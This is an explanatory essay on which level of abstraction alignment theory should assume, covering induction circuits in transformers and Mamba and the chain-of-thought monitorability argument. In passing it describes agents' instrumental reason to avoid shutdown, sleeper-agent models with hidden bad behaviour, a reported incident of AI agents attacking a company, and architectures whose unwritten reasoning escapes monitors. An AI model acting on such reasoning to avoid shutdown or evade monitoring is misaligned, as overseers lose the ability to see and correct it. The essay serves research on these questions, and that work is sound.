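# Choosing the abstraction level for alignment theory: transformers, gradient-trained networks or agents

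## What the three levels assume and how they can be compared

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. An alignment theory is a general account of when and why AI systems will or will not do so. Researchers can state such a theory at different levels of abstraction, depending on how much they assume about the system. Some theories cover only the transformer, the neural network architecture behind most language models since 2017. Others cover every network that learns by gradient descent, whatever its architecture. A third group covers agents in general, meaning anything, artificial or biological, that pursues goals by choosing actions.

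The choice matters because alignment researchers want conclusions about systems that nobody has built yet. A theory of transformers can draw on detailed facts about how transformers compute, but it will not apply to new systems if developers stop building transformers. A theory of agents does not depend on any architecture, but it has less detail to draw on and must assume that future systems will behave like agents.

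### Networks, training and transformers

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The network learns these features during training, without a programmer writing them by hand.

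Training needs a measure of error, which researchers call the loss. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that in fact came next. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training software works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in every weight (the gradient) and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it:

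θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. In practice developers compute the gradient on a small random sample of the data at each step, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The rule doesn't specify an architecture, so a theory of gradient-trained networks might cover many designs at once.

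A transformer is one such design. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vector then passes through a fixed number of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. One part of each layer processes every token separately, and the other part, attention, moves information between tokens. For the current token, attention computes a score against each earlier token, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds in a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. To write a passage, the surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the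 text and runs the computation again.

Developers train such a model in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, it learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Developers have used reinforcement learning to fit models to human preferences and, more recently, to train them on mathematics and code, where software can check the answer.

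### Agents and utility functions

Industry uses the word "agent" for a product made up of a model and the software that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to plan and act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word this way. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines it somewhat more broadly, as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it goes, in an environment that is not fully specified. In alignment theory, an agent is anything that an observer can usefully describe by the goals it pursues and the actions it chooses, such as a chess program or a person.

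The standard way to write down a goal is a utility function, U, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If an action a leads to outcome o with probability P(o | a), the expected utility of the action is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes. An ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Researchers can use this formula to prove things about agents without knowing how they work inside.

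It also permits too much, because if U is zero for every outcome, anything the system does counts as optimal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses this old result from reinforcement learning to show that behaviour alone never settles what a system's goal is, or whether it has a meaningful one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as an agent with the goal of doing so. Calling something an agent is therefore uninformative unless the claim also restricts which goals count.

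### What each level takes for granted

A transformer-level theory assumes attention between tokens, a residual stream and a fixed stack of layers. One claim at this level is that two attention heads in successive layers can work together to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A researcher can check a model's attention weights to see whether any heads do this. A model without attention has no heads, so the claim would need restating before anyone could test it there.

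At the middle level, a theory assumes only that repeated small changes, each chosen to reduce a loss, produced the weights. One example is the quantization hypothesis, from Max Tegmark's research group, which holds that networks learn separate skills, or quanta, and tend to learn the most useful ones first. If the usefulness of the skills falls off according to a power law, the many small jumps from learning them add up to a smooth power-law decline in loss as networks grow. If it is correct, the hypothesis bears on some alignment researchers' fear that a network might suddenly acquire a compact "core" of general intelligence late in training. If a small, and therefore quickly learnable, set of quanta were enough for such a core, the network should have learned it early, because it would have been so useful. The hypothesis may be wrong, but it applies to any architecture.

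An agent-level theory assumes that the system chooses actions according to how well they serve its goals. A typical claim is that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can do nothing more toward that goal once it is off. This claim can be stated without referring to weights, layers or loss, but a developer can't use it to predict when, if ever, a particular network in training will begin to choose actions according to goals.

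Theories at the three levels can be compared on durability and predictive power. A theory's durability is the range of changes in AI design under which its assumptions still hold. Its predictive power is how specific and how correct its claims are about systems that nobody has observed yet. "Some future systems will misbehave" is almost certainly correct but too vague to be useful, and a precise forecast that turns out false is no better. People disagree about how precise a set of claims must be to count as a theory.

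The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can have at most two of three virtues: generality, precision and realism. A theory can be both general and precise if it describes an idealised system. Theorems about perfect expected-utility maximisers, for example, are general and precise, but they may not describe anything that a company will train.

### More assumptions, more results, more ways to be wrong

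In a 2023 forum post, a proponent of the middle level described the choice as a trade-off between robustness and tractability. Alignment research is about future systems, but researchers can observe only present ones, so they have to make assumptions about what the two will have in common. The more they assume, the more they can prove or show by experiment, but the greater the risk that a false assumption undermines their conclusions.

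The argument was against agent foundations, a tradition that studies agents in the abstract and is based mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Much of that work starts from a worry that Nate Soares of MIRI named the "sharp left turn", in which methods that developers find by trial and error keep weaker systems aligned but stop working as capabilities grow. If so, experience with present models gives false comfort, and only general principles are enough. The proponent of the middle level thought this scenario fairly unlikely but accepted it for the sake of argument, and asked how general the principles must be. At least one reader doubted that anyone had described the sharp left turn clearly enough for a research programme to address it.

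On this view, the assumption that future systems will be like the language models of 2023 is too strong, and the assumption that they will be agents of some kind is too weak. Agent foundations helped frame the alignment problem but largely failed to make progress on solving it, and MIRI itself partly gave up on the approach. Assuming that future systems will be neural networks is a middle option that allows experiments, because any regularity that holds for networks in general should be visible in existing ones.

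The middle level also includes a problem that a general theory of agents can hardly address, because the problem arises from how the systems are built. Developers set a network's goal only indirectly, by choosing data and a loss, and hope that the resulting goal is the one they wanted. A network can do well on the training objective and still learn to pursue something else, which researchers call an inner alignment failure. To understand this failure, one has to know which solutions gradient descent tends to settle on when several fit the data equally well.

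In the 2023 argument, the proponent cited the quantization hypothesis and the "lottery ticket" experiments as evidence that such questions have answers. In the experiments, researchers trained image networks, removed most of the connections, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained the small network alone. It performed about as well as the original at roughly a fifth of the size. These results show that experiments on training can uncover facts that look general, but not yet that such facts help with alignment. The proponent also conceded that they were plausible hypotheses which other researchers contested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists such questions among its unsolved research problems, including how to predict the sensitivity of a model's weights to its training data, and which choices of optimiser or architecture most strongly tilt the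 outcome of SGD toward helpful behaviour.

In one reply, the writer guessed that agent-foundations researchers would answer that human values must survive two transitions. In the first, a gradient-trained transformer replaces humans as the smartest thing alive. In the second, that transformer designs a successor that works on some other principle, perhaps a hand-coded search program or a transformer that learns by the update rule of the human brain. On this view, a theory of gradient descent covers the first transition but may not apply to the second, and humanity could not simply stop before the second because that would be as hard as stopping now.

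The reply refutes the view that a theory of gradient-trained networks would always be enough, but it is weaker as an argument about where to start. If the first transition goes badly, humans will no longer be in a position to solve the problem of the second. If it goes well, an aligned system more capable than its makers will be there to help with the second. How much this would help depends on whether the system would be any better at agent foundations than the people who found the subject so hard, and whether it would have time to do the work before someone built the successor.

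### Why the levels do not nest

A theory that assumes both A and B cannot be more likely to have true assumptions than one that assumes only A. If the three levels were nested in this way, with all transformers being gradient-trained networks and all gradient-trained networks being agents, agent theory would be the most durable of the three by definition.

The three levels are not nested. Architecture and training method are facts about how someone built a system, while agency is a claim about how the system behaves. A transformer need not be a gradient-trained network either, since a programmer could write its weights by hand.

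| System | Transformer? | Gradient-trained? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with tools and memory | Yes | Yes | In dispute |
| Convolutional network that labels photographs | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Transformer with hand-written weights | Yes | No | Depends on the weights |
| Chess program with hand-coded search | No | No | Yes, within chess |
| *E. coli* bacterium moving toward sugar | No | No | Arguably |

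The last row comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies agency wherever it may occur. He discusses bacteria and financial markets as examples in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The photograph classifier is the opposite case, a network whose owner can learn nothing about it from agent theory.

So the logical argument does not justify ranking agent theory above the others. The next leading AI system could be a gradient-trained network without being well described as maximising a utility function. The 2023 argument included this point too: researchers disagree so much about whether future systems will fit any such formal description that it is arguably safer to assume only a neural network.

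Whether the agent assumption holds for a given system depends on how "agent" is defined. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. If a maze is changed so that the left turn leads to the cheese, a mouse that knows about the change will go left, whereas a rock will roll downhill whatever the effect. MacDermott and colleagues measure how goal-directed a system is toward a utility function by how well the hypothesis that it is optimising that function predicts its behaviour. A mouse wandering at random scores lowest, and a mouse that always takes the uniquely best path scores highest.

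Both definitions leave something for the observer to decide. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what happens to the second definition when the maze contains no cheese. No path is then better than any other, and aimless walking looks the same as a search. They also ask how anyone could tell the goal of eating this cheese from the goal of eating any cheese, or of not being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness measures the fit between a formal model and a system, and cannot be an objective property of the system alone. Abel and colleagues reach a similar view by arguing that four conditions for agency (a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, a goal, and adapting one's behaviour in pursuit of it) each depend on a prior choice by the observer. For example, an observer could draw the boundary around a whole neural network or around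 its last few layers, and this choice would change some standard quantities in reinforcement learning. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

Agent theory can still be useful despite the arguments in both papers, just as physicists can make predictions even though they choose their frames of reference. But the two arguments do mean that a theorist cannot just assume that future AI systems will be agents and deduce the rest. Someone has to specify which goals to attribute to the systems, and at what level of detail, and show that this description predicts behaviour the theorist has not already seen.

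Evidence on present systems is mixed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that combined several skills. The researchers used subtasks to estimate each model's capability, then measured how much of that capability it used on the whole task. Most models were not fully goal-directed by this measure. The separate estimate of capability matters because a system that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also draws attention to the risk of confusing the two. The models tested date from early 2025, and any shortfall could shrink with further training. It could also grow if the "hot mess" theory, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) sets out to test, is right that more intelligent entities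 become harder to describe through a single goal.

### Two older positions

In November 2016, Paul Christiano argued that alignment research should assume present methods. He focused on "prosaic" AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that can replicate human behaviour and that developers build without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of it at more than 10 percent, which he thought enough to justify a large share of the field's effort. He also argued that powerful AI was more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, which was also the case in which current alignment work would matter most. Finally, he thought it was useful to have a concrete system to study, because whatever developers did build would probably share some of its techniques and problems.

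Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by guessing wrong. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail, and the most likely value of that detail has probability p. Knowing the answer in advance would then speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p. With four equally likely designs, for instance, researchers who pick one blindly do a quarter as well, on average, as researchers who know which is coming. This limit is reassuring only if p is not tiny, and Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were large-scale choices of architecture, of which there were few.

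Christiano wrote this the year before the transformer appeared. An alignment theory tied to the leading architectures of 2016 would have needed rebuilding within a few years, but his assumption that AI would consist of learning systems trained with a great deal of data and computing power still describes the field. He was less accurate about the training method, which he expected to be mainly reinforcement learning. Language models instead got most of their broad abilities from predicting text, and developers added reinforcement learning afterwards.

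In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, Wentworth advises using whatever framework is at hand while looking for results that would still hold in the next one. His example is Emmy Noether's theorem of 1918, which states that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. Noether proved it only for classical systems. Quantum mechanics replaced classical mechanics within decades, and although her proof did not carry over, the principle did and helped physicists find the new laws. Wentworth does not recommend trying to go straight to the next framework, because without such principles there are too many candidates to search. He uses probability theory in his own work, though he knows it cannot capture every kind of abstraction.

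Wentworth's cautionary example is the team of Chris Olah, who pioneered the study of what individual parts of neural networks compute. The team had done impressive work on image networks, but as far as Wentworth could tell from outside, they had to start again from roughly nothing when the field moved to transformers. At a minimum, he asks for principles that hold in both image and text models, and in both transformers and the older convolutional networks. Anyone can test part of a theory's durability this way on existing architectures, without waiting for future ones.

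Writing no later than early 2022, Wentworth expected the next paradigm in less than five years, and that time is nearly up. Models that reason at length before answering are a large change in how developers train and use AI, yet most leading systems are still transformers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But his advice does not depend on the date. The underlying question, which the blogger Scott Alexander asks in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is which common ancestor on the family tree of AI techniques future systems will share with today's language models.

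### Four questions for any theory

A theory's level of abstraction does not by itself determine how durable or predictive it is, so each theory needs to be examined individually. Asking the same four questions about each one makes the results comparable.

1. What does the theory assume? The stated assumptions are only a start. A result about "networks" may have support from transformers alone, and a theorem about "agents" may need an environment simpler than any real one.
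2. What did it predict? A claim made before the experiment counts for more than an explanation supplied afterwards, and a claim that most rival theories would also have made counts for little.
3. What did tests find? This includes which systems researchers tested, how large they were, and whether the effect appeared outside the setting that suggested it.
4. What change in AI design would break it? A change can break a theory in two ways. Cars made the problem of horse manure in city streets disappear, and with it the use of every plan for carting the stuff away. Collisions remained a problem, but the remedies for a runaway horse were of no help with a car.

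## Attention circuits: does a mechanism found in transformers appear in other architectures?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In this field, a circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one identifiable task. In a transformer, two attention heads can form an induction circuit, which copies from earlier text. The second head is called an induction head. Theories of transformers rarely get more specific than this. Because the induction circuit is simple and well studied, it is a good test of whether knowledge about transformers applies to other architectures.

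### How an induction head works

In the text "A B C D A", each letter stands for a token. A model that uses the repetition should predict B next. A transformer can do this in three steps.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds a record of that token to the residual stream. The vector at B now contains the information that A came just before. The vector at C contains a similar record of B, and so on.
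2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second A, with all these records. The matching record is at B, so B gets most of the attention weight.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it has found, B, into the vector at the second A. This raises the model's score for B as the next token.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines an induction head by how it responds to a repeated token. If the same token appears at positions i and j, with i earlier, the head gives high attention weight from j to position i + 1 and raises the score of the token there. This should hold for any tokens at any positions. A model can predict "York" after "New" from its weights alone, but it needs something like induction to complete an invented surname the second time it appears.

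The second head can find B only after the first head, in an earlier layer, has marked B with the token before it, so a single-layer transformer can't contain this circuit.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described the circuit in 2021 in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. The next year, Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked it to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts without changing its weights. Induction heads formed abruptly during training, at the same time as in-context learning sharply improved. The timing alone is weak evidence that the heads support in-context learning, since other things may change at the same point. Experiments that disabled the heads are stronger evidence, but the clearest results come from attention-only models. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, and Barez and colleagues cite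 analyses in which induction heads are only one part of a wider circuit.

### The universality hypothesis

In 2020 Chris Olah's team, then working on image networks, proposed that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, an idea called the universality hypothesis. If it is true, many findings about transformers apply to gradient-trained networks in general, and it matters less which architecture researchers studied first.

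Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the encodings also converge. They consider the weak version better supported, because the evidence for the strong one comes mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. If the strong version holds, researchers might be able to reuse a detector for a dangerous pattern in a new model with little change. If only the weak version holds, they would know roughly what to look for in the new model but would have to find it again.

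### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

A test across architectures needs a language model without attention, such as Mamba. Mamba is a state-space model, a modern kind of recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its state, which it updates roughly as follows:

h_i = F_a(c_i) ∘ h_(i−1) + F_b(c_i)

Here h_i is the state after token i, c_i is a blend of the current token and the three before it, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. F_a determines how much of the old state survives, and F_b determines what the new input adds. Mamba can use only what its state has retained from earlier tokens, while a transformer can go back to each earlier token separately but needs memory that grows with the text.

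*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size. Both models were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, so neither the text nor the tokenizer would explain differences between them.

The researchers needed a unit of comparison that exists in both architectures, so they used features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as an opening bracket or a website address. The researchers didn't compare single neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's neurons. For every layer of both models, they trained a dictionary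 of 24,576 features on vectors of 768 numbers.

They then ran both models on a million tokens and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose responses correlated most closely with its own. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of responses always rise and fall in proportion.

On average, Pythia features had a correlation of 0.74 with their best matches in Mamba. When the researchers trained a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model, the average was 0.81, so even comparing a model with itself gives a score well short of 1. Comparing Pythia with another Pythia trained from a different random seed gave 0.76. Switching to Mamba therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Matching features also tended to sit at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in layer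 6 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. RWKV, another recurrent language model, gave similar but slightly lower figures. A direct comparison of neurons found almost no similarity, so using that method alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

The result has weaknesses. Mamba's 24 layers offered twice as many candidate features as the second Pythia's 12, which may have raised its score a little. More importantly, the pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly features for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a digit, which any text-predicting model probably needs. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. They also matched less well between the two Pythias, so the difference in architecture may not be the cause. Still, the method is least precise for complex features, which presumably include features for something like deception.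 Wang and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders find only some of a model's features, and the rarer ones they miss may differ more between models. All the models were also tiny by current standards.

### Induction without attention heads

Mamba can also complete repeated patterns, and the same team used path patching to look for the components responsible. They took two nearly identical inputs, one containing "A B ... A" and the other "A B′ ... A", where B′ is a different token. They then ran the model on the first input but replaced one internal signal with its value from the second. If the model's score for B drops sharply, that signal was carrying the information that B followed A.

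Replacing the state in layer 17 just before the second A lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 points, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. A drop of 8 points cuts the odds of B against any unaffected token by a factor of about 3,000. Layer 20 had a much smaller effect, up to 2 points, as did layer 12 when the gap was 64 tokens or more. Most other layers had little effect.

The researchers then traced where layer 17 got its information. In a transformer, the previous-token head links A and B at B's position. In Mamba, replacing the input to the state at B changed nothing, but replacing it at the token after B removed most of the effect. Mamba blends the last few tokens before it updates its state, and at the token after B the blend includes both A and B. The model stores the pair there, one token late, and retrieves it when A appears again. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one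 motif. They saw it again in a task where the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and they don't know why it arises.

They conclude that the two architectures implement the same induction algorithm. Both store a token together with its predecessor and use the current token to look up the pair. The comparison is qualitative, as they acknowledge, and doesn't quantify how similar the circuits are.

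Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, also found signs of induction in Mamba, but report that induction needs longer contexts there than in a transformer and grows stronger as a sequence repeats. This is in some tension with the large effect at a gap of 8 tokens, but the two teams measured different things. Mohan and colleagues compared Mamba's states at matching points in a repeated sequence, while the other team used path patching, which measures the effect on the predicted token and so tests copying more directly.

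### Why similar activity need not mean similar function

Mohan and colleagues are much less optimistic about the transfer of features in general. They score Mamba's circuits against a transformer's at 0.78 for activation similarity, 0.57 for architectural equivalence and 0.23 for functional similarity, and report that only 5% of features can transfer between the two. They give no formulas for the scores. Judging by the names, activation similarity compares when the internal units are active, architectural equivalence how the circuits are put together, and functional similarity what the circuits contribute to the model's behaviour.

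They explain the gap by saying that features which look alike often encode different information. Suppose each model has a feature that responds to the word "bank". In one model it might make words about money more likely, and in the other words about rivers. The two features would correlate perfectly, but swapping one for the other would make the predictions worse. The correlations in *Towards Universality* can't rule this out, because they also measure only when features are active. So the two sets of results may be compatible. The 0.78 for activation is close to 0.74, and the disagreement is about function, which the earlier study tested for one circuit and not for features in general.

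The 5% figure is still weak evidence about architecture. The comparison used a version of GPT-2 Small trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles, while Mamba was trained on a much broader collection, so the training text may explain part of the difference. The autoencoders also compressed 768 numbers into 230, whereas those in the earlier study expanded them into 24,576, and compressed units are more likely to mix several concepts. Without a control, such as a second transformer trained from a different seed, we can't tell how low the functional score would be for two models with the same architecture.

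Another of their experiments suggests that the two architectures may store the same knowledge differently. The researchers disturbed the parts of each model they associated with factual knowledge and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. On questions about which network first broadcast a programme, Mamba's perplexity rose from 45 to 220, while the transformer's fell slightly, from 77 to 74. They infer that Mamba keeps facts in relatively few, overlapping places.

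### Function, circuit and research tool

Three things might carry over from transformers to another architecture: the function, the circuit that performs it, and the tool researchers used to find the circuit.

The function carries over to Mamba, which completes repeated patterns without attention. This is the best-supported of the three claims and the least surprising. Text is full of repetition, so copying helps a model predict it, and almost any theory of language models would have predicted this result. The match is also incomplete. Mohan and colleagues note that Mamba often does poorly at in-context learning and at retrieving details from long texts. The fixed size of its state is an obvious possible cause.

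Mamba has no attention heads and keeps no record at B, so only the more abstract description of the transformer circuit, storing pairs and looking them up, carries over. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because any system that completes "A B ... A" must somehow connect the two occurrences of A. But it was not obvious in advance that one layer of Mamba would do most of this computation, since many layers could have shared it evenly. This is modest support for weak universality, from one simple circuit in small models.

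Interpretability tools have transferred fairly well between architectures. Sparse autoencoders and path patching worked on Mamba, and the study of circuits began with image networks before it moved to transformers. Olah's team may have had to look for new circuits after that move, as Wentworth complained, but they kept the same general approach. Other researchers have adapted steering vectors (which shift a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal vectors) and methods for editing stored facts to state-space models, with varying success according to Barez and colleagues.

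Mohan and colleagues used interpretability tools to find a bottleneck in a late layer of Mamba. They steered the model by multiplying selected activity there by 2 or 5, and report an average gain of 8.27% across seven state-space models, several of them variants of Mamba, on six benchmarks. Their figures need checking before anyone relies on them. For Mamba itself, they give an average improvement of 23.32% and a largest improvement of 17.5%, which can't both be right if they are on the same scale. In one control experiment, the steered model scored 72.5%, the same as the unsteered one.

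A change of architecture can also leave a circuit intact but make it harder to study. Many recent transformers use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. These models still use attention, so they could still contain induction heads. But patching becomes harder to interpret, because replacing a signal may change which experts the router picks in later layers, and the effect of the signal is then mixed with the effect of the rerouting. Barez and colleagues add that some models have 256 or more experts in a layer, which greatly increases the number of possible paths to search.

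In hybrid models, which combine attention with state-space layers, either kind of layer could do the copying, so a researcher who found no induction head could not conclude that the model lacks induction. Diffusion language models are a harder case because they fill in many positions at once over repeated passes, so they have no single next-token score of the kind that most patching experiments measure. The literal induction-head account thus depends on attention, while the tools depend on several other features of today's models, including how they route and generate text.

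### What a circuit can tell anyone about alignment

The presence of an induction circuit is almost no evidence of whether a model is aligned, because the model can use it to keep a patient's name consistent through a medical letter or to continue a series of fraudulent emails in the same style. Even with circuits closer to alignment, researchers who understand how a model refuses harmful requests can audit and adjust the refusals, but they can't learn from the circuit which requests the model ought to refuse. Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability helps developers check and control behaviour, and that specifying the right behaviour is a separate problem.

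Another obstacle is that circuits explain behaviour only partially. By the survey's estimate, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it should explain. That gap may be tolerable in a study of copying, but it is more serious in a search for deception, where failing to find a circuit might only mean that it lies in the unexplained part.

Even careful explanations of how a network works can be incomplete. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a task far simpler and better defined than language. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader explanation that included them.

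The more promising results for safety have come from tools that don't require identifying a circuit. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that standard behavioural tests miss. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues detected this behaviour with probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal vectors. A probe can work without anyone knowing how the model computes the behaviour, and a similar classifier could in principle work on Mamba's state.

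An alignment theory also has to predict behaviour nobody has seen yet, and here the evidence is less encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading another model's internal activity and asked them to predict how that model would behave if its situation were different. They did no better than agents that had only read the transcripts.

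## Why transformers need to reason in words, and which designs end that need

Overseers of a recent language model can also read its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out before answering, without using probes or circuits. Developers have trained models to write these steps since 2024, and companies use a second model to scan them for signs of misbehaviour. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

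One reason to give a model's written reasoning some trust is that the transformer architecture makes it hard for the model to reason at length without writing. In principle, the model could still write something different from what it computes.

### A fixed number of steps per token

For each token, a transformer runs once through a fixed number of layers, which the essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts at around 100 in modern frontier models. During this pass, information can't move from a later layer back to an earlier one. If a 60-layer model reaches an intermediate result in its last layer and has to build on it, it can get the result back to layer 1 only by writing a token, which it then reads as part of its input.

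In a 2025 position paper based on this bottleneck, Tomek Korbak and colleagues described chain-of-thought monitorability as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Monitorability is the degree to which someone reading the reasoning can tell what the model is doing. The opportunity exists because a model that needs many sequential steps for a harmful plan should have to write some of them down. It is fragile because a new architecture could remove the bottleneck, and further training could make the text a less accurate record of the computation.

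Complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to compute, supports the first part of this argument. Here a circuit is a diagram of simple operations called gates, unrelated to the circuits of interpretability research. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how many steps must happen in sequence. If each gate adds two numbers, a circuit can add 1,024 numbers with a depth of 10 by adding 512 pairs at once, then adding the results in 256 pairs, and so on.

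In 2022 William Merrill and colleagues showed that constant-depth threshold circuits can do anything an idealised transformer can do without a chain of thought. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. "Constant depth" means that the number of gates may grow with the input length, but the longest chain of gates may not. Under other assumptions about the transformer, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is still very slow. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) showed that a fixed-depth transformer allowed to write T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

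Most complexity theorists believe that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time have no shallow circuit of practical size. One example is planning in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. A transformer would therefore have difficulty doing much planning between one token and the next. But the theorems behind this conclusion describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so a developer would have to measure how long a plan a particular 60-layer model could form without writing out its reasoning.

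### Measuring the unreadable part

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that a model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret. The method treats the model's whole run, including the feeding of each written token back into the network, as one large circuit. It then marks the points that people can read, such as tokens, and looks for the deepest stretch of computation between marked points.

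They define the depth of a network that computes the function f_θ as

Depth(f_θ) = min_C max_P Length(P)

where C ranges over circuits that compute f_θ and P over the paths through a given circuit. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding them or taking the larger, or transform a single number. Because the definition takes the minimum over all circuits, the result doesn't depend on how programmers happened to divide the network into layers. The circuit's size must also be polynomial in the number of weights. Without that limit, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow.

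Finding the true minimum depth is intractable for a real network, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound. The method adds up the depth of the operations along each path from one readable point to the next. For example, suppose a tiny network has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies and then applies its activation function, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies (1), adds four products in pairs (2) and applies its activation function (1), for a depth of 4. The output unit multiplies (1) and adds four products in pairs (2), for a depth of 3, so the total depth is 9.

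The same accounting gives upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The formula for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 8. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does the calculation in seconds. Its bounds are about 28% higher than their hand-calculated ones because it misses some shortcuts.

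Their conclusion that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower now has little support. The program had computed a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model of about the same active size, but they had evaluated the first model on only 512 tokens, and it had just 28 layers. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) applied the program to the Gemma 4 family and got 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a larger model without that design. Both of these figures are upper bounds, so the true order could differ.

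### How the design changes the depth

The differences between architectures are easier to see if we count only layers, not the operations inside them. Suppose a model has 60 layers and reasons for 1,000 steps, writing a token at each step if its design requires one.

| Design | Longest unreadable path | Rough depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | One pass through the layers | 60 |
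| Looped transformer that runs its layers twice per token | Two passes | 120 |
| General recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the tokens | 1,060 |
| Model that feeds its hidden state back at every step | One pass for each step | 60,000 |
| Model with unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | Every earlier step that shaped the memory | No fixed limit |

The transformer writes 1,000 tokens, but each one ends the unreadable path, so the depth stays at 60. In the fourth design, the model's final hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers, goes straight back in as the next input. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and Meta's COCONUT is an early example. Developers have a reason to want it, because reducing a hidden state to a single token discards most of its information. Counting the operations inside the layers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of this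 design at O(L·T_cot(log T + log D)), where L is the number of layers, T_cot the number of reasoning steps and D the length of the vectors. The formula for an ordinary transformer is the same without the factor T_cot.

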